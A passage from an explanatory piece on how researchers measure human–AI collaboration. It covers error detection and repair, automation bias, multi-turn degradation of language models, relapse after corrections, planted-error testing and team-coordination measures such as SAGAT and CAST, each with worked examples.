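Asking at the start what "active" meant would have spared the analyst in session B a wrong chart. But no pair asks every useful question, so researchers also need to score what happens after an error. Recovery takes four steps: someone notices the error, someone points it out, one of the partners corrects it, and the correction lasts until the end of the session.

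Suppose that session B ran for 14 turns, counting both partners' turns. The important ones were:

- Turn 2: the assistant draws a chart of customers who logged in, but the analyst meant customers who bought something.
- Turn 4: the assistant splits the chart by region. The analyst thinks the totals look high but doesn't mention it.
- Turn 7: the analyst writes that the totals can't be right.
- Turn 8: the assistant removes duplicate accounts, which weren't the problem.
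- Turn 9: the analyst explains what "active" means.
- Turn 10: the assistant redraws the chart from purchases.
- Turn 12: the assistant adds last year's figures, but counts logins again.
- Turn 14: after another complaint, the assistant corrects those figures too.

| Step | Measures | Session B |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | detection rate (errors noticed ÷ errors made); turns to detection | 1 of 1; 2 turns (turn 2 to turn 4) |
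| Signalling | share of noticed errors that somebody raises; turns from noticing to signal | 1 of 1; 3 turns (turn 4 to turn 7) |
| Correcting | share of signalled errors that somebody fixes; turns from signal to correction | 1 of 1; 3 turns (turn 7 to turn 10) |
| Lasting | relapse rate (corrections later undone ÷ corrections made) | 1 of 2 |

The log doesn't show what the analyst thought at turn 4. To find out, a researcher would have to ask the analyst to think aloud or to go through a recording afterwards. With the log alone, the researcher can't separate the time the analyst took to notice the error from the time they took to signal it, and can measure only the total delay of five turns. The difference matters to a developer because clearer output might help users who notice errors late but not those who notice them and keep quiet.

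The total number of errors is also hard to establish because it includes errors that neither partner found. Researchers should report delays in minutes as well as turns, since an agent can work for an hour in a single turn.

### Whether the user notices

Automation bias is the human-factors term for people's tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for themselves. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people on a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. People who had it missed events that it failed to report, and sometimes followed its wrong advice even though fully reliable instruments contradicted it. People without it did better at monitoring.

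Both kinds of failure can happen with an AI assistant. The analyst who accepts the login chart has followed wrong advice. If the data also lacks a month of purchases and the assistant doesn't mention it, the analyst may never look for the missing month. The second failure is harder to find in a log because the assistant made no statement for the user to accept or reject.

The share of advice that people accept is a poor measure of automation bias, because accepting 90% of it is sensible if 90% of it is right. Schemmer and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, have people answer alone, see the AI's advice and then answer again. They calculate two ratios:

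- relative AI reliance = switches from a wrong answer to correct advice ÷ all cases with a wrong first answer and correct advice
- relative self-reliance = correct answers kept against wrong advice ÷ all cases with a correct first answer and wrong advice

Here is an invented example with 100 decisions by one person:

| First answer | Advice | Cases | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | 40 | 30 |
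| Correct | Wrong | 20 | 8 |
| Correct | Correct | 30 | 30 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 |

The person's relative AI reliance is 30 / 40, or 75%, and their relative self-reliance is 8 / 20, or 40%. Their accuracy rises from 50% to 68%. Someone who accepted all the advice would be 70% accurate, with ratios of 100% and 0%. Judged by accuracy alone, blind acceptance is therefore better than this person's judgement, even though someone who accepts everything never catches the assistant's errors.

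The ratios require the person's own first answer, which users of an assistant often don't have. The analyst, for example, asked for a chart because they hadn't made one. Asking people to commit to an answer first may also make them check the advice more carefully than they normally would. The ratios also exclude cases in which the person and the AI make the same mistake.

Agreement can mislead when both partners rely on the same evidence. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, a study led from MIT, model a person who chooses between two answers by weighing their own evidence and the AI's:

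ℓ = w_H ℓ_H + w_A ℓ_A

Here ℓ_H and ℓ_A measure how strongly the human's and the AI's evidence favours one answer over the other, and the w's are the weights the person gives each. A rational person would discount any evidence the AI repeats. People who don't notice the repetition count the same evidence twice, an error economists call correlation neglect.

Suppose a doctor has four independent and equally informative clues, and is right 84% of the time. Under the model's assumptions, a fifth clue from an assistant would raise this to 87%. If the assistant instead repeats one of the four and the doctor treats it as new, accuracy falls to 83%, because the doctor counts that clue twice.

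In this model, repetition changes the answer only when the doctor's evidence and the AI's support different answers. When they agree, any positive weights give the same answer, and double counting only makes the doctor more confident. That still matters in a long session, because a confident user has less reason to keep checking. For example, if the analyst asks whether the totals are right and the assistant confirms them from the same table of logins, the analyst learns nothing about the definition but may stop worrying.

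The harm from unnoticed repetition follows from the model's equations, and the data provide little direct evidence of it. Kong and colleagues applied the model to the ChatBench data, in which the AI's evidence overlapped relatively little with the participants' own, so they could estimate awareness of the overlap only weakly. WebWire's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, a press release about the study, still describes the harm as a key finding.

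The evidence of undertrust was much clearer. Participants gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. In a simulation, correcting this added about 2.6 percentage points of accuracy with GPT-4o and almost nothing with the weaker Llama model. Distrust also partly offsets double counting, so persuading users to trust an assistant more won't always make them more accurate.

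Researchers who use the two ratios could also ask people how confident they are before and after they see the advice. If confidence rises when both the person and the assistant are wrong, the assistant is making the error harder to notice.

### Who starts a repair and who completes it

Conversation analysts study recordings of ordinary talk in fine detail. In *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation*, Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks (1977) distinguish starting a repair from completing it. Either the speaker of the faulty turn or the partner can do each, which gives four combinations. For an assistant's faulty chart, they might look like this:

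| Who starts | Who completes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Assistant | the assistant notices that it counted logins and redraws the chart |
| Assistant | Analyst | the assistant doubts its choice of column and the analyst names the right one |
| Analyst | Assistant | the analyst says the totals look wrong and the assistant finds the cause |
| Analyst | Analyst | the analyst spots the wrong column and changes it |

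In conversation, speakers correct most of their own errors. They get the first opportunity, and listeners who notice a problem usually point it out and let the speaker fix it. In studies of assistants, researchers should separately count each combination of who points out an error and who fixes it, because a single total would hide work shifting between the user and the assistant. The coding scheme also needs a rule for repairs that both contribute to. In session B, for example, the analyst started the repair, the assistant tried the wrong fix, and the analyst then supplied the definition the assistant needed to complete it.

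*Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* (Dingemanse et al., 2015) compared informal conversation in 12 languages from eight language families. In all of them, listeners signaled a problem in three ways: with an open signal such as "huh?", with a question about a particular part such as "who?", or by proposing an interpretation for the speaker to confirm. People tended to choose the most specific signal they could, which saves the speaker from guessing what went wrong. On average, listeners started a repair about once every 1.4 minutes.

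That frequency is not a sensible target for an assistant, because a listener can interrupt within seconds, while a user may receive a 20-page report in one turn. It is more useful to record how specific each signal is. When the user said "The totals can't be right," the assistant removed duplicates. Asking "Did you count logins?" would probably have saved two turns.

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied how people handle such trouble in 249,834 conversations on the Claude.ai website from April and May 2026. Anthropic, which makes Claude, ran the analysis and shared only aggregate results to protect users' privacy. A language model labelled each conversation for "friction", meaning anything that slowed the user's progress, from a vague request to a false statement by the assistant.

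Friction appeared in 49.7% of conversations. The model attributed 19% of these cases to the user, 39% to the assistant and 42% to a combination, typically a vague request that the assistant then misread. Users tried actively to recover in 78.7% of conversations with friction. The labels also recorded whether the friction was productive, meaning that it led to clarification, refinement or learning:

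| User's response | Conversations with productive friction |
|---|---|
| Challenging the assistant's reasoning | 81.5% |
| Correcting a factual error | 76.8% |
| Asking questions to clarify the problem | 67.1% |
| All direct repairs | 61.8% |

Rewording the request failed more often. The table doesn't prove that users should challenge the assistant more, because people probably use different responses for different problems. A user who can challenge the reasoning already knows roughly what is wrong, while one who keeps rewording a request may not.

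The labels are also uncertain. For each type of label, Shao and colleagues compared the model's choices with human ones on ten conversations from another dataset. Accuracy was 56% at first, and they revised the instructions until it reached 100% on the same conversations. This shows they could fit the instructions to those ten conversations, but it is weak evidence of accuracy on a quarter of a million others.

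### Whether the assistant corrects its own assumptions

An assistant can sometimes discover its own mistake when a later message contradicts something it assumed. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested this with "sharded" instructions, which split a complete request into pieces. One original request was to work out how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the sharded version, a simulated user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then reveals the other facts, at most one per turn.

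An assistant that answers immediately has to make assumptions and then give them up as the facts arrive. The simulated user only adds information and doesn't complain about wrong answers, so the assistant has to start correcting its errors without being told about them.

Laban and colleagues ran 15 models on 600 instructions for writing code, querying databases, calling software tools, solving mathematics problems, describing tables and summarising documents. Average performance was 90% when the whole request came in one message and 65% when it was sharded, or split across several messages. Rewording explained little of the loss, since putting all the pieces into one bulleted message preserved 95% of the original performance.

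They ran each model ten times on every version of an instruction to find out whether it had become less capable or just less consistent:

- aptitude = the 90th percentile of the scores, a measure of the model's good runs
- unreliability = the 90th percentile − the 10th percentile, the gap between good and bad runs

Suppose a model's good and bad runs score 95 and 75 when it gets the whole request. Its aptitude is 95 and its unreliability is 20. If the scores are 70 and 50 with the sharded version, its aptitude has fallen but its unreliability is still 20. If they are 95 and 35, its aptitude is unchanged but its unreliability has risen to 60. Starting a new conversation might well help in the second case but not in the first.

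On average, aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%, so Laban and colleagues conclude that the models mainly became less reliable. They found that the models attempted full answers too early, relied too much on their previous wrong answers and wrote long replies that introduced further assumptions. Reducing the randomness of the models' output did not solve the problem. Repeating all the earlier facts in each new message raised GPT-4o's score from 59% to 65%, still far below the 93% it scored when given the whole request at once.

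The scoring exaggerates the contrast between aptitude and reliability. Four of the six tasks are scored either 0 or 100. If a model solves one of these tasks in eight of ten runs and another in only two, both tasks have an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100. A large fall in the success rate can therefore leave aptitude unchanged and appear entirely as unreliability. Researchers should also report the average score, and preferably use the two percentiles on tasks with graded scores.

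Newer models still lose performance in such tests. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports a retest by Laban's team in which the loss shrank from 39% to 33%. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python programming.

*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) tested ten models on questions that required facts from several documents. When a search system supplied the documents, revealing the question bit by bit lowered answer quality by 11.7% on average and raised unreliability by 47%, while the strongest runs stayed fairly stable. The paper's main score gives partial credit for partly correct answers, so this is somewhat better evidence that reliability is the main problem.

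Results for individual models vary greatly by task. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) reports that when requests arrived in pieces, GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy fell only from 96% to 93% on code but from 94% to 43% on database queries. Five of the eight models in the paper's main comparison scored 42% or 43% on database tasks split up this way. Such similar scores across different models suggest that something in the test may also be holding scores down.

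None of these experiments includes the strongest models of late 2026. The users were also simulated and followed a script, whereas a real person might object as soon as they saw a wrong answer.

### Whether the correction lasts

Chen and colleagues also tested what happens when a user changes a requirement partway through. In one of their examples, a customer first wants four bags and then considers buying two. The correct total falls from $300 to $150 if the customer accepts the change, but stays at $300 if the customer rejects it. A third version adds two clarifying messages that change nothing.

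| Version of the task | Average accuracy, eight models |
|---|---|
| Whole request in one message | 91.7% |
| Request in pieces | 55.4% |
| In pieces, with clarification | 51.0% |
| In pieces, with an accepted change | 49.9% |
| In pieces, with a rejected change | 47.4% |

The accepted change works much like a correction, because it replaces an earlier requirement. Chen and colleagues found that when models got a task right without the change and wrong with it, 31% of the wrong final answers contained the old requirement, a direct sign of relapse. But accuracy after an accepted change was only 1.1 percentage points lower than after a clarification that changed nothing, so most of the additional loss seems to come from lengthening the conversation.

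Rejected changes were harder for the models to ignore. After a user rejected a proposal, 60 per cent of the new failures contained it. So a relapse test should include ideas that the partners discussed and dropped, as well as errors they corrected.

Assistants sometimes relapse because their old replies remain in the conversation and influence the new ones. In an example from *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a benchmark of long dialogues, the user revised a price several times, but Gemini 3.1 Pro then reported an outdated one. Its earlier replies still contained the old values.

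*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation by replaying sharded conversations with the same user messages but with each earlier assistant reply replaced by "Acknowledged". On tasks scored as right or wrong, this turned 303 of 595 failures (51%) into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes (15%) into failures. The same edit improved results on tasks that involved calling software tools but worsened them on code, presumably because earlier drafts contained useful work.

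Some of these reversals probably happened by chance. When Li and colleagues repeated 60 of their most influential single-reply edits, only 43 had the same kind of effect in all three runs. Still, replaying a conversation with one reply edited can show whether that reply caused a later failure, if the user's later messages still make sense after the edit.

Corrections can also damage parts of the work that were already right. A June 2026 evaluation of deep research agents, which search for sources and write long reports, scored each report against a list of criteria before and after revision. When the agents reviewed their own reports, they met new criteria and failed previously met ones at nearly equal rates, so the reports hardly improved. One round of feedback on gaps in their research raised scores by about 8 to 15 points. Further rounds didn't add to the gain, because agents that rewrote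 the whole report failed up to 24% of the criteria they had previously met.

A smaller percentage of breakages can cancel out a larger percentage of fixes. Suppose a report meets 60 of 100 criteria. An agent that fixes 35% of the 40 unmet criteria gains 14. If it also breaks 24% of the 60 met criteria, it loses about 14, and the score barely changes. A user who asked for one change would have to reread the entire report to find out what else had changed. Evaluators should report fixes and breakages separately.

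*Interactive Evaluation of Large Language Models for Multi-Requirement Software Engineering Tasks*, by Rontogiannis, Peyrard and colleagues, measures how well models use feedback on programming tasks whose parts depend on each other. Each of its 55 tasks has a list of requirements. In one, the program must load a set of tweets, clean them, convert them to numbers, train a classifier and save its accuracy. A requirement counts as met only if the program also meets those it depends on. A second model, which has a reference solution, gives hints about what is wrong, and the first model revises its program.

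The averages below are percentages of requirements met, with GPT-4.1-mini giving the hints:

| Model | Before hints | After hints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 35.5 | 6.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.8 | 54.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55.0 | 45.6 |
| o3-mini | 55.8 | 56.7 |
| o4-mini | 50.6 | 58.9 |

o4-mini started behind two of the others and finished first, so the ranking on first attempts did not predict the ranking after feedback. GPT-4.1-mini got worse, even though experts rated the hints it gave at 4.3 out of 5 on average. GPT-3.5 often failed to reproduce the complete program when it revised it. These models are old, and scores varied widely between tasks, so differences as small as o3-mini's mean little.

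The dependency rule also affects how much a hint can raise the score. In a chain of five requirements, a hint that fixes the first could raise the score from 0 to 100%, while one that fixes the last could add only 20 points. A fair comparison of how well two models use feedback would therefore start both from the same faulty program. Because the hints identify the error, the benchmark tests whether models can correct errors but not whether they notice them.

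### Planting errors to find out what people miss

A low number of repairs can mean that the assistant made few errors or that nobody noticed them. The Claude.ai study has the same ambiguity, because conversations without friction include those that went well and those in which the user unknowingly left with a wrong answer. The finding by Imai and colleagues that productive sessions contained fewer repairs is also ambiguous, although their separate quality scores should reveal errors that damaged the product.

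Researchers can resolve the ambiguity by planting errors whose number and location they know. Suppose that they run 20 sessions with each of two assistants and secretly change one correct detail in every session:

| | Assistant X | Assistant Y |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant's own errors that users repaired | 18 | 18 |
| Planted errors that users noticed | 18 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Detection rate | 90% | 20% |
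| Estimated total of the assistant's own errors | 18 / 0.9 = 20 | 18 / 0.2 = 90 |

The two assistants have the same repair count, but users probably missed about 2 of X's errors and 72 of Y's. Software testers have long used this method, known as error seeding, to estimate how many bugs remain in a program. The estimate assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. If planted errors are easier to find, the detection rate will be too high and the estimate of remaining errors too low. The assumption is more plausible when the planted errors are taken from mistakes that assistants made in earlier sessions.

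Researchers should also count how often users challenge correct work. A user who questions every sentence will find all the planted errors, but with so much effort that the assistant would be useless. Some sessions should contain no planted errors, because people who encounter one every time will soon start looking for them.

The same method can test whether the assistant notices the user's mistakes. The researcher might give the analyst a data file with the labels for logins and purchases swapped, and record whether the assistant questions the totals. This tests error detection more directly than disrupting a whole team does. Cutting off one member's messages, for instance, also tests how well the team coordinates.

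To measure all four steps, the experimenter has to continue the session after the correction and include turns in which the error could return. In session B, the relapse appeared only when the analyst asked for last year's figures, two turns after the chart was right. An experimenter who stopped at turn 10 would have recorded a complete recovery. At the end, the experimenter should tell participants about the planted errors and remove any that remain, especially if someone will use the product.

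## Measuring coordination: shared knowledge, awareness and response to disruption

Planted errors show whether the partners catch mistakes in the work. But partners can each do their own part correctly and still get a poor result because one of them didn't pass on information. Suppose the analyst's manager emails halfway through the session to say that refunded purchases no longer count. The assistant can't read the email, so the chart will be right only if the analyst tells the assistant about the change and the assistant updates everything the change affects.

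Team-cognition researchers agree that good teams anticipate what each member will need, but disagree about whether to measure this ability by what members know or how they interact.

### What the members know

A shared mental model is an understanding of the task, or of the team, that members hold in common. To measure it, researchers give each member the same list of concepts from the task and ask how closely related each pair of concepts is. A program called Pathfinder keeps the strongest links and draws each member's ratings as a network. Researchers can then compare two networks:

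similarity = links found in both networks ÷ links found in at least one

Suppose a drone pilot's network has six links and a photographer's has five, with four links in common. Together they have seven different links, so the similarity is 4/7, or 0.57. Two members with identical but mistaken networks would score 1, so some researchers also compare each network with an expert's.

A team has transactive memory when its members know different things and know who knows what. The pilot doesn't need to know the right shutter speed if they know to ask the photographer. In Lewis's 2003 questionnaire, members answer questions about three parts of transactive memory: whether they have different expertise, trust each other's knowledge, and work together smoothly.

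DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010), in *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork*, pooled 65 studies to estimate how well such measures predict a team's performance. After correction for unreliable measurement, the overall correlation was 0.38, which corresponds to about 14% of the variation in performance. Measures of the transactive-memory type correlated more strongly with performance (0.44) than those of the shared-mental-model type (0.32). Measures of the team's behaviour and cohesion together explained 11.6% of the variation, and adding team cognition raised this to 18.4%.

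The correlation was higher when people judged the performance (0.44) than when researchers used an objective score such as targets hit (0.31). Some judges may have given good marks to teams whose members merely seemed to understand each other. The ranking of the two types reversed when Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues (2017) updated the database in *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork*, with the shared-mental-model type becoming the better predictor of performance. All of these figures are correlations, so part of the relationship could come from success helping members to understand each other.

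*Conditioning team cognition* (2023), a later meta-analysis, found that team cognition mattered most when little else about the team, such as its leadership, structure or technology, supported good performance. A user and an assistant who share a complete written log may need to remember less about each other than a crew talking over a radio, because they can look things up.

### What the members do

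In 2013, Nancy Cooke and others proposed a rival theory, interactive team cognition. They argued that a team's thinking consists of its members' communication and coordination, so researchers should measure the team as a unit rather than add up its members' knowledge. *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) points out that a team can have the right knowledge in the right places and still fail because nobody passes it on in time.

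The meta-analysis gives this theory only partial support. Measures of knowledge added a good deal even after researchers had accounted for behaviour, but they should add little if interaction is all that matters. The two kinds of measure overlap, though. Lewis's questionnaire is supposed to measure a memory system, yet people who answer its questions about how smoothly the work went are describing interaction.

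The same disagreement exists among methods for measuring situation awareness, or knowing what is going on and what is likely to happen next. The best-known method, Mica Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), tests each person's knowledge. The experimenter freezes a simulation at an unpredictable moment, blanks the screens and asks three kinds of questions. A drone pilot might have to give the current altitude, judge whether the fuel will last for the remaining targets, and predict where the aircraft will be in two minutes. The experimenter then checks the answers against the simulator's records.

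SAGAT doesn't depend on people's opinions of their own awareness, and they answer its questions during the task, before they can reconstruct events. However, each freeze interrupts the task, and the questions may draw attention to things the pilot had been ignoring. The score can also underrate a team, because a pilot who doesn't know the fuel level gets the question wrong even if they would have asked the navigator before it mattered.

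Coordinated Awareness of Situation by Teams (CAST), developed by Gorman, Cooke and Winner, tests how a team responds to change. The experimenter creates a "roadblock", for example by closing a route or cutting the channel between two members, and records who notices, who tells whom and who acts. If the navigator's messages stop reaching the pilot, the pilot might notice the silence and ask the photographer to relay them. According to Cooke and colleagues, a team does well if it perceives the change and corrects for it in time, using only the members who are needed. A crew that notices a broken channel still responds badly if everyone stops working to discuss it.

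### A program in the pilot's seat

Cooke, Demir, McNeese and others used these measures to study what happens when a program replaces one member of a crew. In their drone simulation, a navigator supplied the route and its restrictions, a pilot controlled height and speed, and a photographer took pictures of targets. The three communicated by text chat. For each target, the navigator had to send information to the pilot, the pilot had to agree on a suitable height and speed with the photographer, and the photographer had to report whether the picture was good.

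The synthetic pilot was built on ACT-R, a computer model of human thought processes. It averaged 889 points in 120 test runs with simple software partners, while human pilots in the experiment averaged 767. The comparison is loose because the human pilots had human partners, but it gave good reason to expect the synthetic pilot to be a capable crew member.

In the main experiment, ten crews had the program as their pilot, ten had an ordinary participant and ten had a highly trained experimenter. Each crew flew five 40-minute missions, the last with many more targets. Crews received a mission score, and also an efficiency score for each target. The efficiency score began at 1,000 and lost one point for every second the crew spent near the target and 200 points for a bad or missed picture.

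| | Program as pilot | Ordinary participant | Trained experimenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission score | same as ordinary crews | same as program crews | highest |
| Target efficiency | lowest | middle | highest |
| Roadblocks overcome | same as ordinary crews | same as program crews | most |
| Information | mostly pulled | mostly pushed | mostly pushed |
| Coordination | rigid | unstable | in between |

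Pushing information means sending it before anyone asks, and pulling it means asking for it. The program could request what it needed but did not anticipate what the navigator and photographer would need, or when. The human members of its crews adjusted how they communicated and picked up the same habits.

Some of that adjustment may have come from people's expectations. In an earlier experiment, every pilot was human, but some crews believed theirs was a program. Those crews planned less, gave the pilot more suggestions, exchanged messages in a more regular pattern and handled targets less efficiently. A trial that compares an AI partner with a human one therefore measures the effect of people's beliefs about their partner as well as the partner's behaviour. To separate the two, researchers would need a condition in which people are wrong about whether their partner is human.

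A third experiment tested how crews responded to disruption. A trained experimenter imitated the synthetic pilot for ten missions. Crews faced faulty displays, failures of the pilot itself and, in the last mission, a cyber-attack. With practice, they overcame more of the display faults but fewer of the pilot's failures, a difference that an average over all three kinds of disruption would have hidden. Unless the later failures were harder, more experience with the artificial teammate did not help crews cope when it failed.

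### Turning a message log into a number

The experimenters used recurrence analysis, which measures how often a pattern repeats, to describe coordination as rigid or unstable. For each minute of a 40-minute mission, they recorded which of the three members had sent a message. They then compared every minute with every other minute and counted a pair as a repeat if the same members had written in both.

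Some repeats are isolated, while others belong to a longer sequence that the crew goes through again. Determinism is the percentage of repeats that belong to such a sequence:

determinism = repeats that are part of a repeated sequence ÷ all repeats

The invented logs below each cover six minutes. One person writes in each minute, either the navigator (N), the pilot (P) or the photographer (C, for camera). A sequence must last at least two minutes.

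| | Log | Repeats | Repeats in a sequence | Determinism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid crew | N P C N P C | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| Mixed crew | N P C C N P | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| Loose crew | N P C P N C | 3 | 0 | 0% |

Each member sends two messages in all three crews, so message counts would not distinguish the crews. In the mixed crew, the sequence N P occurs twice, which accounts for two of the repeats. The third repeat is isolated and comes from the photographer's two messages.

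A crew with a fixed routine works well as long as each target resembles the last. When a channel fails, somebody has to send a message outside the routine, and a rigid crew is slow to do so. In a very loose crew, members can't rely on information arriving when they need it, so they wait or ask again. The best crews in the main experiment had a recognisable routine but departed from it when circumstances changed, a pattern the experimenters call metastable.

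That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it, because the trained experimenters also knew the task and sent the right information at the right time. Their crews might have done well for those reasons, with moderate determinism as a by-product. There is also no known ideal value. The plotted example crews scored 52% with the program, 34% with an ordinary pilot and 47% with a trained one, but an ordinary crew in the earlier experiment scored 46%. Among the crews facing failures, one that overcame all three kinds scored 48% and one that overcame only the display fault scored 54%. The second crew's navigator sent nothing during the pilot's failure, which is clear from a CAST record but can't be inferred from the six-point difference.

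Stretches in which nobody writes also raise determinism, because each silent minute matches every other. Much of the program crews' high determinism came from such stretches. A crew that has stopped communicating can therefore get the same score as one following a strict routine.

The measure is uninformative in an ordinary chat with an assistant, because the user and the assistant alternate by design and determinism is 100% however well they work together. Researchers could instead label each turn by its content, such as a request, a question or a correction, and look for repeated sequences of those labels. They could then find places where corrections and new drafts alternate, but they would have to check the drafts separately to tell whether the partners were stuck or steadily improving the work.

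### How much the AI talks and how fast it acts

*The Social Cost of an AI Teammate*, which Nia Nixon and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, published in July 2026, also took its measures from a chat log. Students had 18 minutes to decide whether to send rescuers after a stranded climber. Sixteen teams had two students and an AI with the persona of a fellow student, and 17 had three students. According to SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026), the AI talked the most in all 16 of its teams, but its messages contained less new information than the students'.

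The students in those teams also responded less to each other. Their score for taking up teammates' contributions averaged 0.065, against 0.098 in the all-student teams. They also reported a lower sense of belonging (4.58 against 5.27), though the statistical significance of that result was borderline.

The teams with an AI had one fewer student, which could by itself change how students respond to each other. *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"* (Graffius, 2026) adds that the AI was a single small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with a fixed persona and a limit of 50 tokens per message. The study also had no strong measure of how good the decisions were. It is good evidence about one talkative chatbot in newly formed teams, but it only weakly supports claims about AI teammates in general.

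The effect on relations between students can't arise when one person works with one assistant. The comparison of volume with new information still applies, since an assistant can produce most of the words in a session while mostly rephrasing what the user wrote. But a low newness score isn't always bad. An assistant that repeats the analyst's definition of "active" before drawing the chart adds no information, but it lets the analyst correct a misunderstanding.

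Speed can upset coordination even if the AI's decisions stay the same. Roessling, McDonald and Gonzalez (2026), in *Temporal Alignment Impacts Human–AI Collaboration in a Cooperative Task*, used Overcooked, a game in which two players put onions in a pot, plate the soup and deliver it. In one study, 91 people played with an AI that acted on every frame of the game. In the other, 85 people played with the same AI slowed to the pace of human players. The researchers divided the mixed pairs' deliveries by those of the better unmixed kind of pair, either two people or two AIs:

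complementarity = deliveries by mixed pairs ÷ deliveries by the better unmixed pairs

The ratio was 0.13 at full speed and 0.75 at human speed. But slowing the AI also removed the lead that pairs of AIs had over pairs of people, so the mixed pairs were compared with a lower score. For example, a mixed pair that delivers six soups would have a ratio of 0.30 if the best unmixed pairs deliver 20, and 0.75 if they deliver eight. Roessling and colleagues conclude that matching the speeds did not improve the teams' overall performance.

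Slowing the AI did change the division of labour. People did more than the fast AI at every step of the recipe, but when the AI was slowed, it mainly handled onions while people did more of the plating and delivery. The fast version may have worked badly with people because the AI had trained only with partners who acted as often as it did. An AI trained with slower partners might not need slowing down. For assistants, the study is a reason to record when each partner acts as well as what they do. A coding agent that changes ten files while the user is reading the first may leave the user with no useful way to take part.

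### Which measures suit an assistant

Questionnaires about mutual knowledge are less informative when one partner is an AI assistant, because the assistant's answers are hard to interpret. An assistant will rate its trust in an analyst's expertise at 4 out of 5, but nobody has shown that such a rating predicts whether it will ask the analyst for a fact only the analyst knows. Its concept ratings have the same weakness. Riedl et al. (2024) describe how people who use the same names for things come to see a task in the same way, but an assistant's use of the right terms is doubtful evidence of understanding, as is its ability to finish the user's sentence.

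The user's half is still worth measuring, provided that researchers check the answers. They could ask the analyst which of ten jobs the assistant will do correctly, and then have the assistant do all ten. An analyst who correctly predicts that it will add up columns reliably but misread the company's abbreviations has an accurate idea of who knows what.

Researchers can also use SAGAT to test the user's awareness. A researcher could pause a session with an agent, ask the user which files the agent has changed, what it is doing now and what it will do next, and then check the answers against the log. To test the assistant without interrupting the session, the researcher can copy the session and question the copy while the original continues. Correct answers would show only that the assistant can retrieve the information, since it might state the new definition of "active" correctly and still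 count logins.

Tests under disruption avoid this difficulty because they score what each partner does. Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, tested 18 models on 240 tasks, each in three versions. The model first worked alone with all the facts, then in a team where nothing went wrong, and then in a team where a scripted teammate caused a problem. A task counted only if the model could solve it alone, so failures in the team were unlikely to be due to lack of ability. Scores were between 20.2 and 46.6 points lower when the teammate caused a problem than when nothing went wrong.

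One group of tasks serves the same purpose as a transactive-memory questionnaire. In these tasks, a teammate has the fact that decides the answer but doesn't realise it matters, so the model has to ask for it. GPT-6 Astra passed 91% of these tests, Claude Fable 5.1 74% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 13%. All the teammates were scripts or other models, so the results cover only the model's side of the coordination and don't show whether a busy person would notice or answer its question.

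### A perturbation test for a user and an assistant

A similar test with real users could work as follows. The user and the assistant have 40 minutes to prepare a sales report with ten parts, including charts, tables and a summary. After 20 minutes, a notice announces that refunded purchases no longer count. The change affects four of the parts and leaves six as they were. Researchers assign sessions at random to four conditions:

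- no notice
- a notice that goes only to the user, by email
- a notice that goes only to the assistant, in a data guide that it has to consult for the next step
- an irrelevant notice to the assistant, such as a new name for a column that the report doesn't use

Before the sessions, they test the assistant by giving it the new rule at the start of the task, and keep only the reports it can complete correctly, as Wu and colleagues did. Each person takes part in only one disrupted session, so that no one learns to expect a change.

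The scoring follows CAST. Researchers record whether the partner who received the notice told the other before the next draft, what share of the four affected parts changed correctly, and what share of the other six were still right at the end. They also record the minutes from the notice to the first fully correct report, and count the sessions that never produce one, to measure speed and success separately. They then compare the average quality of the reports with and without the change.

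Here are invented results for two assistants, with 20 sessions in each condition. In every row but the last, the change is the one to refunds and only the assistant received the notice.

| | Assistant X | Assistant Y |
|---|---|---|
| Told the user about the change | 18 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Affected parts updated | 85% | 90% |
| Unaffected parts still right | 98% | 75% |
| Fully correct reports | 15 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
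| Average quality without the change | 80 | 84 |
| Average quality with the change | 76 | 68 |
| Loss from the change | 4 | 16 |
| Interrupted the user about the irrelevant notice | 3 of 20 | 1 of 20 |

Y produces the better report when nothing changes, and it updates slightly more of the affected parts when something does. But it rewrites the whole report to do so, which damages parts that were right, and it usually doesn't mention the new rule. A user who presents Y's figures may be unable to explain why they differ from last month's. X interrupts users unnecessarily a little more often, but most would probably accept that to avoid these problems.

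Reports should always show the loss next to the two quality scores used to calculate it. An assistant that scores 40 without the change and 39 with it loses only one point because its score was already low.

When the notice goes to the user, the assistant can still affect how likely the user is to pass it on, even though a failure to do so looks like the user's fault. An assistant that states the definition it is using at the top of each draft, for example, reminds the user that the definition is out of date. Since researchers assign users to assistants at random, they can test for this effect by comparing how often each assistant's users pass the notice on.

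## Separating the assistant's contribution from the user's

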